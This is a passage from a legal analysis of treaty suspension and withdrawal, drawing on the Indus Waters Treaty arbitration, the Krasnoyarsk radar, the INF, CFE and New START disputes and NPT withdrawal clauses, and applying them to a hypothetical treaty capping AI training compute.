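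On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance with immediate effect" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. It informed Pakistan by letter on 24 April. Pakistan denied any involvement in the attack. In a reply of 26 April, which the former law minister quoted in Dawn, Pakistan invited India to bring any claim of breach under the treaty's dispute procedure and offered to help set up a new court of arbitration urgently if necessary.

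India did not accept the offer. Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* reports that India stopped attending the two states' joint commission, sharing data on the rivers and taking part in dispute proceedings. It did not divert the water, largely because it lacked the infrastructure for large-scale diversion. India never formally invoked the Convention's articles on material breach or changed circumstances, and presented its action as a countermeasure.

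The Vienna Convention would not have applied directly. India is not a party to it, and Bar and Bench's *Unilateral Abeyance* points out that Pakistan has never ratified it and that it covers only treaties concluded after it came into force. The dispute therefore depended on the 1960 treaty and customary international law. Early legal opinion was not all against India. Völkerrechtsblog's *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith* (2025) argued that India's decision could not be dismissed as a simple breach.

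### Why a dispute clause survives a claimed suspension

The arbitrators first had to decide whether they could continue. India's foreign ministry maintained that while the treaty was in abeyance, India was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations" (Dawn, *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension*). If that were right, India would also have released itself from arbitration.

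On 27 June 2025 the court unanimously rejected this result. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the court found that the treaty continues in force until both states agree to end it and has no provision for one state to suspend it alone. It reasoned that letting either state halt a case already under way would undermine the treaty's compulsory dispute procedure. It also applied a customary rule that later events cannot remove jurisdiction once proceedings have begun. IPRI's *Supplemental Award in Indus Waters Case* (2025) points out that the International Court had applied the same rule in *Nicaragua v. Colombia*. The arbitrators did not decide whether India had any justification for the abeyance, because no justification could have stopped the case.

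India had lost a similar argument more than fifty years earlier. In early 1971 hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and blew it up, and India banned Pakistani civil aircraft from its airspace. Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, under two aviation treaties of 1944. India replied that the treaties no longer operated between the two countries, partly because Pakistan's conduct over the hijacking had been a material breach. It argued that the Council therefore had nothing to interpret or apply.

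The International Court ruled against India in August 1972. It held that a state cannot disable a treaty's dispute clause just by suspending the treaty, because one purpose of the clause may be to test whether the suspension is valid. The Court said that if a mere allegation could defeat such clauses, all of them would become "potentially a dead letter".

Under this rule, if the compute-cap treaty named a standing tribunal, A could not escape review by proposing to suspend the tribunal's jurisdiction along with other provisions. But the invented treaty has no dispute clause, so the rule does not help here. Even with such a clause, the rule would preserve review of the suspension without settling whether it was justified.

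### The award of 31 August 2026

The arbitrators reached that question after Pakistan filed a new application on 4 March 2026, asking for a halt to part of the work at Ratle. Hussain (2026), in *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague*, reports that Pakistan also requested a ruling on the treaty's status, because the court could hardly order India to comply with a treaty that might no longer be in force. The court held hearings from 26 to 28 April without India, and took India's case from official letters and public statements.

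On 31 August the court decided unanimously that India had no grounds to suspend or terminate the treaty, which "remains fully in force", according to the press release that Arab News quoted. It was the first ruling by any international court on whether the abeyance was valid.

Daily Pakistan's *Blow to India as Hague Court keeps Indus Waters Treaty fully alive* reports that the arbitrators treated India's use of "abeyance" as an attempt to suspend or terminate the treaty, because the word does not appear in the treaty and has no established technical meaning in treaty law. A government therefore gains nothing by choosing an unfamiliar word. If A "pauses" its compliance with the cap, a tribunal will still ask whether A has met the conditions for suspension.

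ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. The court rejected sovereignty as a ground, because states must perform the treaties they have made. It then considered three possible material breaches by Pakistan.

India had complained that Pakistan refused to renegotiate the treaty. The court answered that the treaty creates no duty to negotiate amendments, and that the diplomatic correspondence showed Pakistan was willing to talk anyway. India also complained that Pakistan had obstructed its hydroelectric projects through objections and litigation. But the treaty gives Pakistan the right to object and to use the dispute procedure, and India had not alleged that Pakistan abused that right.

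The most serious accusation was that Pakistan sponsored terrorism. The court did not decide whether this was true, but held that even if it were, it would not be a material breach of the Indus Waters Treaty, which regulates only the use of the rivers. The court also found no evidence that terrorism had prevented India from building on the western rivers, where India has completed several plants and is working on more.

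This is consistent with *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, in which the International Court held that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify terminating it, though other wrongs may justify countermeasures. If A could prove conclusively that B's hackers had stolen a model from one of A's laboratories, it would have a serious grievance, but not a ground for suspending a treaty that covers only training runs, declarations and inspections. For theft to be a ground for suspension, the drafters would have to add it to the treaty's prohibitions.

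India also cited population growth, energy needs, new dam technology and climate change, but ThePrint reports that none of these met the conditions for a fundamental change of circumstances. The court found that no international armed conflict existed between the two states at the time, and that this treaty would continue to operate during one.

Finally, the arbitrators held that the abeyance could not be a lawful countermeasure, in part because it would disable the dispute procedure and prevent India from later resuming performance. The same objections would apply to a party to a compute cap that closed its sites, stopped keeping records and refused to appear before a tribunal.

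ThePrint mentions no separate finding on the notice India gave. The court had little need for one, because notice cannot make up for the lack of a legal ground. The case therefore doesn't settle how much of Article 65 is customary law, or how long India would have had to wait if Pakistan had broken the treaty.

The award has limits as a precedent because nobody appeared for India to test Pakistan's arguments or refine India's. The award's reasoning on material breach still seems sound. India accused Pakistan of something the treaty does not regulate, and a good advocate could not easily have changed that.

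### India's reply

India does not accept that the court exists in law. Its foreign ministry said that the court's rulings "will have no effect on India's actions" at its projects and that the treaty remained in abeyance, according to The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*. According to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*, India considers the neutral expert the proper body for these technical questions and argues that the treaty does not permit a second set of proceedings on the same issues. It therefore calls the court "illegally constituted" and has boycotted it throughout.

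Building on this objection, India's foreign ministry called the creation of the court a serious breach of the treaty, and an article distributed by the Embassy of India, Thimphu (2026) made a related argument under Article 60. The court had unanimously rejected India's objections to its competence in July 2023, and the treaty generally leaves such questions to the court itself. India can respond that a court that was not validly created cannot confirm its own legal existence. Every international tribunal faces some version of this argument, and if it succeeded, any government could avoid a ruling by disputing the tribunal's composition. Pakistan's request for arbitration also came first, which makes it harder to portray the court as an attempt to escape the neutral expert.

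The award has changed little in practice so far. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) describes a treaty that is still legally in force but increasingly dysfunctional. A party to an AI agreement could likewise tolerate an adverse ruling in order to keep the model it had trained.

### When a mistaken suspension becomes a breach

If A had no valid ground, its attempt to suspend the treaty has no legal effect and the cap still binds A. Article 60(3)(a) treats an unjustified repudiation as a material breach, so A's attempt may give B the right to suspend.

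A mistaken suspension is not always a repudiation, though. Party A could reply that it still accepts the treaty as a whole and believed in good faith that it could temporarily suspend one duty. India's statement that it was no longer bound by any obligation comes closer to repudiation, although India also set a condition for ending the abeyance.

This distinction stops protecting A once it starts a large training run. When the run passes the limit, A violates an essential provision, which is a material breach under Article 60(3)(b) whatever A calls its decision. B could then invoke that breach through the same notice procedure, and C, D and E might be able to do so too. If B had not breached the treaty, A's mistake would have given B a lawful way to carry out the training run that A feared.

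The outcome could be even worse for A if B was guilty but A could not prove it. A's violation would be on record, perhaps in its own formal instrument, and B's would still be only an allegation. Under the reasoning applied against Hungary, B should not be able to rely on a breach that its own secret run had provoked. But A would have to prove the secret run to use that defence, and it had already failed to do so.

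Much of this danger arises only when A stops performing its treaty obligations, because until then it can still revoke its notice. A state that starts training on the day it gives notice does not have this protection.

The accused party may not want to use its new right either. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), the arbitrators found in August 2025 that India must generally let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's use. If Pakistan suspended the treaty in response to India's conduct, it would release India from that duty. Pakistan has instead insisted that the treaty is still in force. C, D and E might do the same after a breach by A, because a cap that only some states observe could still be safer for them than no cap.

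Violations on both sides do not cancel the treaty either. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary had unlawfully abandoned its works and Czechoslovakia had unlawfully diverted the river, but the Court held that the treaty was still in force. It did not want states to be able to set a treaty aside on the ground that both had failed to comply. Unless they agreed otherwise, each had to compensate the other for the damage it had caused. Compensation would be much harder to calculate for a breach of a compute cap. A tribunal could estimate what A had spent on its model, but could not easily value the lead A had gained over four competitors.

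### Freezing a suspicious site without suspending

The Indus arbitrators granted Pakistan interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until a final decision. A might need such measures more than a right to suspend. Pakistan asked for them before the court had decided whether the design of the Ratle plant violated the treaty, and the neutral expert's decision is not due until July 2027.

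It had to show only that the rights it claimed were plausible and that the measures were necessary. ThePrint reports that, on its schedule, India would have finished much of the concrete work before the expert ruled, and that removing reinforced concrete afterwards would have been extremely difficult and costly. The court therefore barred India from pouring concrete for the dam wall and the power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the expert's final decision. It also ordered India to report changes to its construction schedule, and refused two other measures because it found them unnecessary.

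These orders can cover preparatory construction of the kind that gave Hungary no ground to terminate its treaty in 1992. Given plausible evidence, a tribunal could order B to keep the chips in its undeclared building switched off and sealed while inspectors found out what they were for. A would stay within the cap in the meantime. If A's suspicion was mistaken, B would lose some weeks of computing time, and no party would have broken the treaty.

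Pakistan waited 180 days for its orders, and India has said that it will ignore them. A wait that long would be too slow if B needs only six weeks to finish a training run. The five states would also have to create the tribunal in advance. A would have a lawful way to act on suspicion if the treaty gave a standing panel a few days to decide on a seal. The treaty could also let a party suspend the cap if another party breaks the seal or refuses to allow it. A would then have to prove only the broken seal or the refusal.

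## How states have suspended arms-control treaties

The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow never had a tribunal that could freeze activity at a suspicious site. Each government decided for itself whether the other was cheating and how long to wait before responding. Between 2007 and 2023, one or both of them suspended three such treaties, with notice ranging from none to about 150 days. In an earlier dispute over a Soviet radar in Siberia, the United States considered declaring a material breach but never did, and it kept complying with the treaty.

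### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Such a defence needs large radars, which take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward, but exempted radars that track objects in space.

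In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Work had been under way for several years, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery. On 23 January 1984, in a public report to Congress, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of "almost certainly" violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building the radar (Reagan Library, 1984). He added that the United States was continuing to carry out its own obligations.

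Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The American case rested mostly on the radar's location and the direction it faced, both of which satellites could see. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. American officials were less sure of its purpose. Many suspected that it would direct interceptor missiles in a war, but by 1988 the director of the CIA, William Webster, thought it probably filled a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. Even an early-warning radar was unlawful in that location. Similarly, if a compute-cap treaty banned large numbers of chips outside declared sites, A would not have to prove what B did with the chips to show a breach.

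The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* reported that a group of Americans who visited the site in 1987 disputed that the radar broke the treaty. The State Department answered that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter.

In July 1988, ahead of a five-yearly review of the treaty, Reagan's advisers debated whether to call the radar a material breach. Colin Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a staff paper on the choice with *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. The United States had already found a violation, so it could respond in any way that stayed within the treaty's limits. It had to declare a material breach only if it wanted to suspend part of the treaty, which no agency had proposed.

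The advisers disagreed first about the law. In the US State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, the representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on, and another adviser reported that the State Department's lawyer agreed. Powell's paper gives the better answer. The treaty restricted such radars because they take years to build, which would give the other side warning of a national defence. By the time the radar was half built, the United States had already lost some of that warning. Hungary lost its case over the Danube because the preparations it complained of were not yet a breach, but the ABM Treaty was meant to restrict preparations.

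Most of the meeting was about politics, though. Max Kampelman, the State Department's counselor, called "material breach" magic words that would signal an intention to leave the treaty, and hardly anyone in the room wanted to leave. His colleague John Whitehead pointed out that the Soviet Union was better placed to exploit the treaty's collapse. Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, wanted to declare the breach and work out a response later, because he doubted that any future president would dare to declare it if Reagan did not.

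Some of them also feared the procedure. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, predicted that the Soviet Union would use the Vienna Convention to bring the United States before the UN Secretary-General and arbitration committees, and that "we will be tied up for years". He was probably wrong, because neither country had accepted compulsory conciliation, but his prediction was still another argument against using Article 60 at all.

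After the review ended on 31 August 1988, the US government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) announced that the United States would "have to consider" declaring a material breach. It also reserved all US rights, which guarded against a later claim that the United States had acquiesced. The Soviet government's *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988), issued the next day, repeated Moscow's space-tracking claim and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. Moscow offered to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans accepted the treaty "in the form in which it was signed in 1972", a condition aimed at Reagan's missile-defence programme.

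Reagan left office without deciding whether to change the finding to a material breach. On 18 January 1989, two days before his term ended, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to do so, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

That September, Mikhail Gorbachev promised President Bush in a letter that he would take the radar down without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it. The admission came exactly 2,100 days after Reagan's public accusation, and the Soviets did not begin dismantling the station until the following spring.

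Meanwhile, the United States had refused to conclude any new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. It had no obligation to conclude one, so it needed neither notice nor legal grounds to refuse. The pressure seems to have worked, as Shevardnadze said that dismantling the radar opened the way to the next agreement. But the United States had time to wait, because the CIA believed in 1988 that the radar was three or four years from working. B might finish a training run in weeks.

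### The 9M729 missile and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States began raising concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2013, and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a right to inspect the other's sites.

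The US State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what American officials had told Russia privately, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that made the missile and its launcher. By the American account, Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed. It acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its Russian designation, and then claimed that the missile could not fly beyond 500 kilometres.

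Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the accusation publicly on 30 November 2018. He said Russia had first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant to be based on land, and had then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful, but together they gave Russia a banned weapon. A developer could evade a compute cap in a similar way by splitting a training run into parts that each stay under the cap.

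Russia responded on 23 January 2019 by showing foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile container and saying the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at it. No independent body tested either side's account. Aljahani (2020), in *Legality of suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, concludes that nobody can determine whether the suspensions were lawful without evidence for the grounds each side invoked. Aljahani suggests that arbitration, mediation or a court might have settled the question.

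For four years the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty without calling the violation a material breach. Part of the pressure to decide came from Congress, whose defence legislation for 2019 required the president to state whether Russia was in material breach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, to the dismay of European allies.

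On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The length of the notice seems to have had little to do with Article 65. *What's Happening with the INF Treaty?* (Anderson 2018) cites media reports that the administration had planned to announce an immediate exit until European governments persuaded it to go more slowly. Pompeo said the Europeans had asked for more time. In return, NATO strongly supported the American finding in its *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). That support had political value but no function under Article 60, because no NATO member other than the United States was a party to the treaty. After the Soviet Union broke up, the remaining parties were Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

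On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations, citing customary international law, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Anderson had predicted this combination. A state must normally keep complying until its notice of withdrawal runs out, but the suspension freed the United States from complying during those six months.

Xiouri (2020), in *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, thinks that the US suspension of the treaty rested on the customary version of Article 60(2)(c), the rule written with disarmament in mind. Because the treaty had more than two parties, the United States could not terminate it alone for breach. Xiouri also criticises the United States for saying it was suspending *its* obligations, as if Russia's would continue, because a suspension under the law of treaties releases both sides from their obligations to each other.

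### Were 60 days enough?

Article 65 would have required three months' notice, so the suspension could not have taken effect before 4 March 2019, thirty days later than it did. Otherwise, the American note looks much like an Article 65 notice, since it was in writing, named the proposed measure and gave the reason. The exception for special urgency would not have helped much, because the United States had by then been discussing the missile with Russia for more than five years.

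However, only customary law bound the United States, and it may require no more than notice and a fair chance to reply. The American case is respectable by that standard. American officials counted more than 30 meetings with Russia about the missile, including two sessions of the treaty's commission for compliance disputes. Russia had had time to respond since 2013, so a third month of notice would probably have added little.

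But Russia denied the breach, so Article 65 would have entitled it to an attempt at settlement, however long the notice. The United States could reply that the earlier meetings were that attempt and had reached a deadlock. Trump's announcement in October weakens this reply, because a government that has already decided to leave is not obviously using the notice period to find a solution.

Hagiwara (2021), in *Suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty prior to its withdrawal*, found that before the International Law Commission drafted its rules, states had mostly just mentioned a right to suspend in diplomatic or political documents. The few cases of serious breach from that period do not show how a state was supposed to suspend a treaty.

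### Russia's mirror suspension

President Putin promised a "symmetrical" response and announced Russia's suspension on 2 February, the same day as the American one, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). A presidential decree followed on 4 March, and the lower house of parliament passed a law on 18 June. Russia justified the suspension by citing American violations. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, dated them to 1999, when the United States began testing armed drones that he said had the same characteristics as banned cruise missiles (Behles, *Russia Announces Suspension of Nuclear Arms Control Treaty with the U.S*, 2019).

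If that was a material breach, Russia had tolerated it for almost twenty years, and the United States could have argued that Russia had acquiesced. Russia would have had a stronger argument if it had relied on the American suspension, but only if that suspension was unlawful. A lawful suspension is not a breach, as Xiouri points out, and it would already have stopped the treaty from operating between the two countries without any decision by Putin. Either way, Russia gave no notice, and nobody seems to have objected much. By then the United States had no wish to hold Russia to a waiting period.

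### The CFE Treaty: no accusation of cheating needed

Everyone agreed on the facts behind Russia's suspension of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), so proof was not an issue. The 1990 treaty limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and Warsaw Pact members could keep in Europe. Putin announced a moratorium on 26 April 2007. After an emergency conference failed in June, Russia notified the other parties on 14 July and stopped implementing the treaty on 12 December.

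Russia claimed exceptional circumstances affecting its security. NATO had admitted former Warsaw Pact states, and its members had not ratified a 1999 update to the treaty that reflected the changed alliances. NATO governments replied that they were waiting for Russia to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when it signed the update.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let a party withdraw for extraordinary events on 150 days' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia used the withdrawal clause's language and notice period to suspend the treaty, apparently on the theory that a right to leave includes a lesser right to pause. The Vienna Convention, which applied between Russia and several other parties, such as Poland, does not treat a withdrawal clause as permission to suspend, even though a pause does less damage than an exit. The distinction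 matters because a state that withdraws gives up its claims on the other parties, which discourages it from leaving. By suspending instead, Russia stopped reporting its forces and admitting inspectors while the other parties continued to perform.

A claim under Article 62 would not have been much stronger. NATO's enlargement may have been unforeseen in 1990, and Russia now found its existing limits less convenient, but the enlargement did not radically transform what Russia had to do under the treaty.

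The NATO states had a fairly strong claim that Russia had been in breach of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe since December 2007, but they tried diplomacy for almost four years before responding in kind. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop carrying out certain obligations towards Russia alone, mainly data exchanges and inspections, and its allies did the same. The treaty continued to operate in full among the other parties. The measure resembles both a countermeasure and a suspension by a specially affected party. It worked because a state can withhold information and inspections from one party while still providing them to the others, whereas it could not suspend a compute cap towards only one party.

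Russia eventually withdrew from the treaty, effective 7 November 2023. The NATO allies announced the same day that they would suspend it, and the American suspension took effect on 7 December. The United States argued that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party, had fundamentally changed the circumstances on which consent to the treaty had rested. The allies could hardly have relied on a continuing breach, since Russia was no longer a party. The American argument fits Article 62 much better than a Russian one would have, because the treaty had existed to balance NATO against forces that were now mostly Russian. Without Russia, the allies would have been limiting their own forces for the benefit of very few other states.

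A state can also use suspension to get around a ban on withdrawal. In July 2025 Ukraine suspended the convention banning anti-personnel mines, under which a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* finds little guidance on such a suspension in the Vienna Convention or customary international law. If the drafters ruled out withdrawal during a war because that is when people most need the ban, it would be odd if a state could achieve the same result by calling its exit a suspension.

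Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely case for invoking Article 62 in an AI agreement is that a non-signatory gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But the parties could easily foresee this when they negotiated, which would defeat the claim.

### New START: a suspension the other side rejected

New START, in force from 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and extended the treaty for five years in early 2021. The United States wanted inspections to resume, but in August 2022 Russia claimed a temporary exemption from them for its sites. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission.

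In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in non-compliance on both points, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Russia did not claim to have admitted inspectors or held the meeting, so the two governments disagreed only about whether it had an excuse. The United States argued that the exemption clause was for particular conditions at particular sites, and Russia had named none. Russia had complained that sanctions and closed airspace kept its own inspectors from travelling. The United States answered that they could take commercial flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. Because Russia did not dispute the facts, the United States had an easier case to prove than it had over the 9M729 missile. A refused inspection under an AI agreement would be easier to prove than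 a secret training run for the same reason.

Even so, it was Russia, not the United States, that suspended the treaty. The Russian foreign ministry rejected the American finding on 8 February, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes it as ruling out concessions until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy". Putin announced the suspension in a speech on 21 February, and it took effect a week later. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat".

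One of Russia's two grounds was changed circumstances, meaning American hostility and support for Ukraine. Under Article 62, a state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an international obligation owed to another party to the treaty. Most governments regarded the invasion of Ukraine as a violation of the UN Charter, so the United States could argue that Russia had caused the change it complained of.

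Russia's other ground was material breach. It accused the United States of removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the treaty's count after converting them in ways that Russia could not verify. This was in principle the stronger claim because, if true, it would concern the treaty's central limits. But Russia had made the complaint in 2018 and still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021, so under Article 45 it would lose the right to invoke the breach. The Soviet reservation on acquiescence might not cover an express agreement such as the extension, and the Convention does not bind the United States in any case.

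The United States did not accept Russia's suspension of New START. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (1 June 2023) called the suspension "legally invalid" and maintained that Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it. The United States then stopped performing some of its own obligations, including notifications about the location and status of missiles and launchers. If it had suspended the treaty too, it would have released Russia from the duties it wanted Russia to perform. The United States could also resume the notifications at any time.

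The legal argument had little practical effect. Russia said it would respect the numerical limits, but inspections never resumed. New START expired in February 2026 with the suspension still in place, almost three years after Putin's speech. A suspension is supposed to be temporary, but if a treaty has a fixed end date, a state can maintain the suspension until the treaty expires.

### Where the time went

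In the breach cases, legal notice periods took up very little of the time. The 60 days' notice under the INF Treaty followed about 1,590 days of public accusations, so giving the three months in Article 65 would have lengthened the process by about 2%. No court or tribunal reviewed the suspension in any of these cases, and no state was held to the three months. Russia gave longer notice under the CFE Treaty in 2007, but it took that period from the treaty's own withdrawal clause.

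These cases do not show that custom has no waiting period, because the states concerned did not publicly claim a legal right to act without one. Russia's suspension of New START, which took effect a week after Putin announced it, is an especially poor precedent because the United States rejected it. The American notice of 2018 is more useful to a state in A's position, provided that state can also show a long record of trying to settle the dispute.

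Proving a violation took longer than the legal steps, but less time than the dates suggest. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union about six months after satellites first detected the Krasnoyarsk radar, and formally found Russia in violation roughly a year after raising the 9M729 missile with it. It was confident enough to make these accusations long before it could convince the other side, and it never convinced Russia in the INF case. Politics mostly determined what happened after the accusations. Governments wanted to save the treaty, keep their allies together or avoid a confrontation, and in 1988 the United States had no response ready that required suspension.

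The long delays are therefore a poor guide to how fast a state could move. If the United States had wanted to suspend the INF Treaty in 2014, it could have sent the same 60-day notice then, on much the same legal basis. An AI agreement would put governments under more pressure to act quickly, because a rival's training run might finish before the second round of talks.

The table counts calendar days. Where the exact date of an event is uncertain, the figure is approximate.

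| Case | Ground claimed | Time before notice or announcement | From notice or announcement to suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk, United States | Violation; material breach considered but never declared | No notice; 2,100 days from public accusation to Soviet admission | No suspension |
| CFE, Russia, 2007 | Exceptional circumstances | 79 days from Putin's first announcement to formal notice | About 150 days |
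| CFE, United States towards Russia only, 2011 | Russia's failure to perform | 1,441 days from the start of Russia's suspension | None |
| INF, United States, 2019 | Material breach | About 1,590 days from public accusation | 60 days |
| INF, Russia, 2019 | American violations | Almost 20 years from the first alleged violation | None |
| New START, Russia, 2023 | Changed circumstances and material breach | About 5 years from the complaint about converted weapons | 7 days |
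| New START, United States, 2023 | Countermeasures, with no suspension | 100 days from Putin's speech to the statement of 1 June | No suspension |
| CFE, United States, 2023 | Changed circumstances | None; announced the day Russia's withdrawal took effect | 30 days |

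## Withdrawal clauses that cite extraordinary events

Most major arms-control treaties since 1963 contain an extraordinary-events clause, which lets a party withdraw if it decides that such events have jeopardized its supreme interests. When the United States suspended the INF Treaty in 2019, it also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under that treaty's clause, which does not mention breach. For a state that suspects cheating but cannot prove it, using such a clause is often safer than invoking Article 60.

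The invented treaty has no withdrawal clause, so A cannot use this route. Suppose the five states had copied the best-known such clause, Article X(1) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. Its other parties may not acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### What Article X(1) requires

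Article X(1) gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A departing state therefore does not need anyone's permission, and Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, describes the right as unilateral. But the right has conditions, and Nielsen and Simpson (2004) read the sentence as a compromise between American and Soviet positions because it starts from a state's unconditional freedom to leave and then attaches requirements.

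A party may leave if it "decides" that those requirements are met. The departing state therefore makes the first assessment, and the treaty does not provide for anyone to review it.

The treaty does not define "extraordinary events". "Extraordinary" must exclude the ordinary tensions of international politics, and one view is that the parties must have considered the event unforeseeable or at least very unlikely. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, rejects a requirement of unforeseeability like the one in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. During the negotiations, many states suggested that another party's failure to comply could justify withdrawal, even though parties to an arms-control treaty can foresee cheating.

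The events must also be "related to the subject matter" of the treaty. For the NPT, that clearly covers nuclear threats, the spread of nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. Evans thinks a state could reasonably stretch the phrase to cover security in general, since arms control exists to reduce conflict. Read that way, the phrase would exclude very little. Under a compute cap, a rival's secret data centre would be related to the subject matter, but a border dispute would not.

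"Supreme interests" presumably means national security. The events must already "have jeopardized" those interests, so a danger that might arise in a few years is not enough. The harm itself can still be in the future, as long as present events have already created the danger.

Finally, the departing state must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events it relies on. It need not prove those events, but it must commit itself to a factual account that other governments can check, which may be awkward if the facts come from its intelligence service.

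### The clause of 1963

The wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A 1962 American and British draft listed specific grounds for withdrawal, including another party's failure to observe the treaty and a nuclear explosion by a state outside it. The final text replaced the list with "extraordinary events", which covered both of these grounds and many others.

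The 1963 clause required three months' notice to the other parties but no explanation. The NPT's negotiators added the requirements to state reasons and to notify the Security Council. George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, co-wrote *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 2005), which reports that Brazil objected in March 1968 that these additions limited the right to leave. The Soviet delegate defended them, arguing that the treaty's effectiveness was tied to the Council's responsibility for international peace.

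Later drafters copied the clause with different notice periods, and some of them left out the Security Council.

| Treaty and clause | Notice | Extraordinary events required | Reasons required | Security Council notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Article IV | 3 months | Yes | No | No |
| NPT (1968), Article X(1) | 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article XIII(2) | 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
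| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), Article XV(2) | 6 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| INF Treaty (1987), Article XV(2) | 6 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992), Article XV(2) | At least 6 months | No | No | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI(2) | 90 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force), Article IX | 6 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
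| New START (2010), Article XIV(3) | 3 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | 12 months | Yes | Yes | No |

Notice periods only loosely match the danger of the weapons. A state can leave the ban on biological weapons in half the time it needed to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed only unarmed observation flights. Finke suggests four months for an agreement to limit AI.

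### Leaving over a suspected breach

If the compute-cap treaty contained Article X(1), A could cite the power draw at the undeclared building, the missing chips and B's refusal to explain either. A would not have to show that B had trained anything. It could state that, because of these events, it could no longer rely on the cap for its security.

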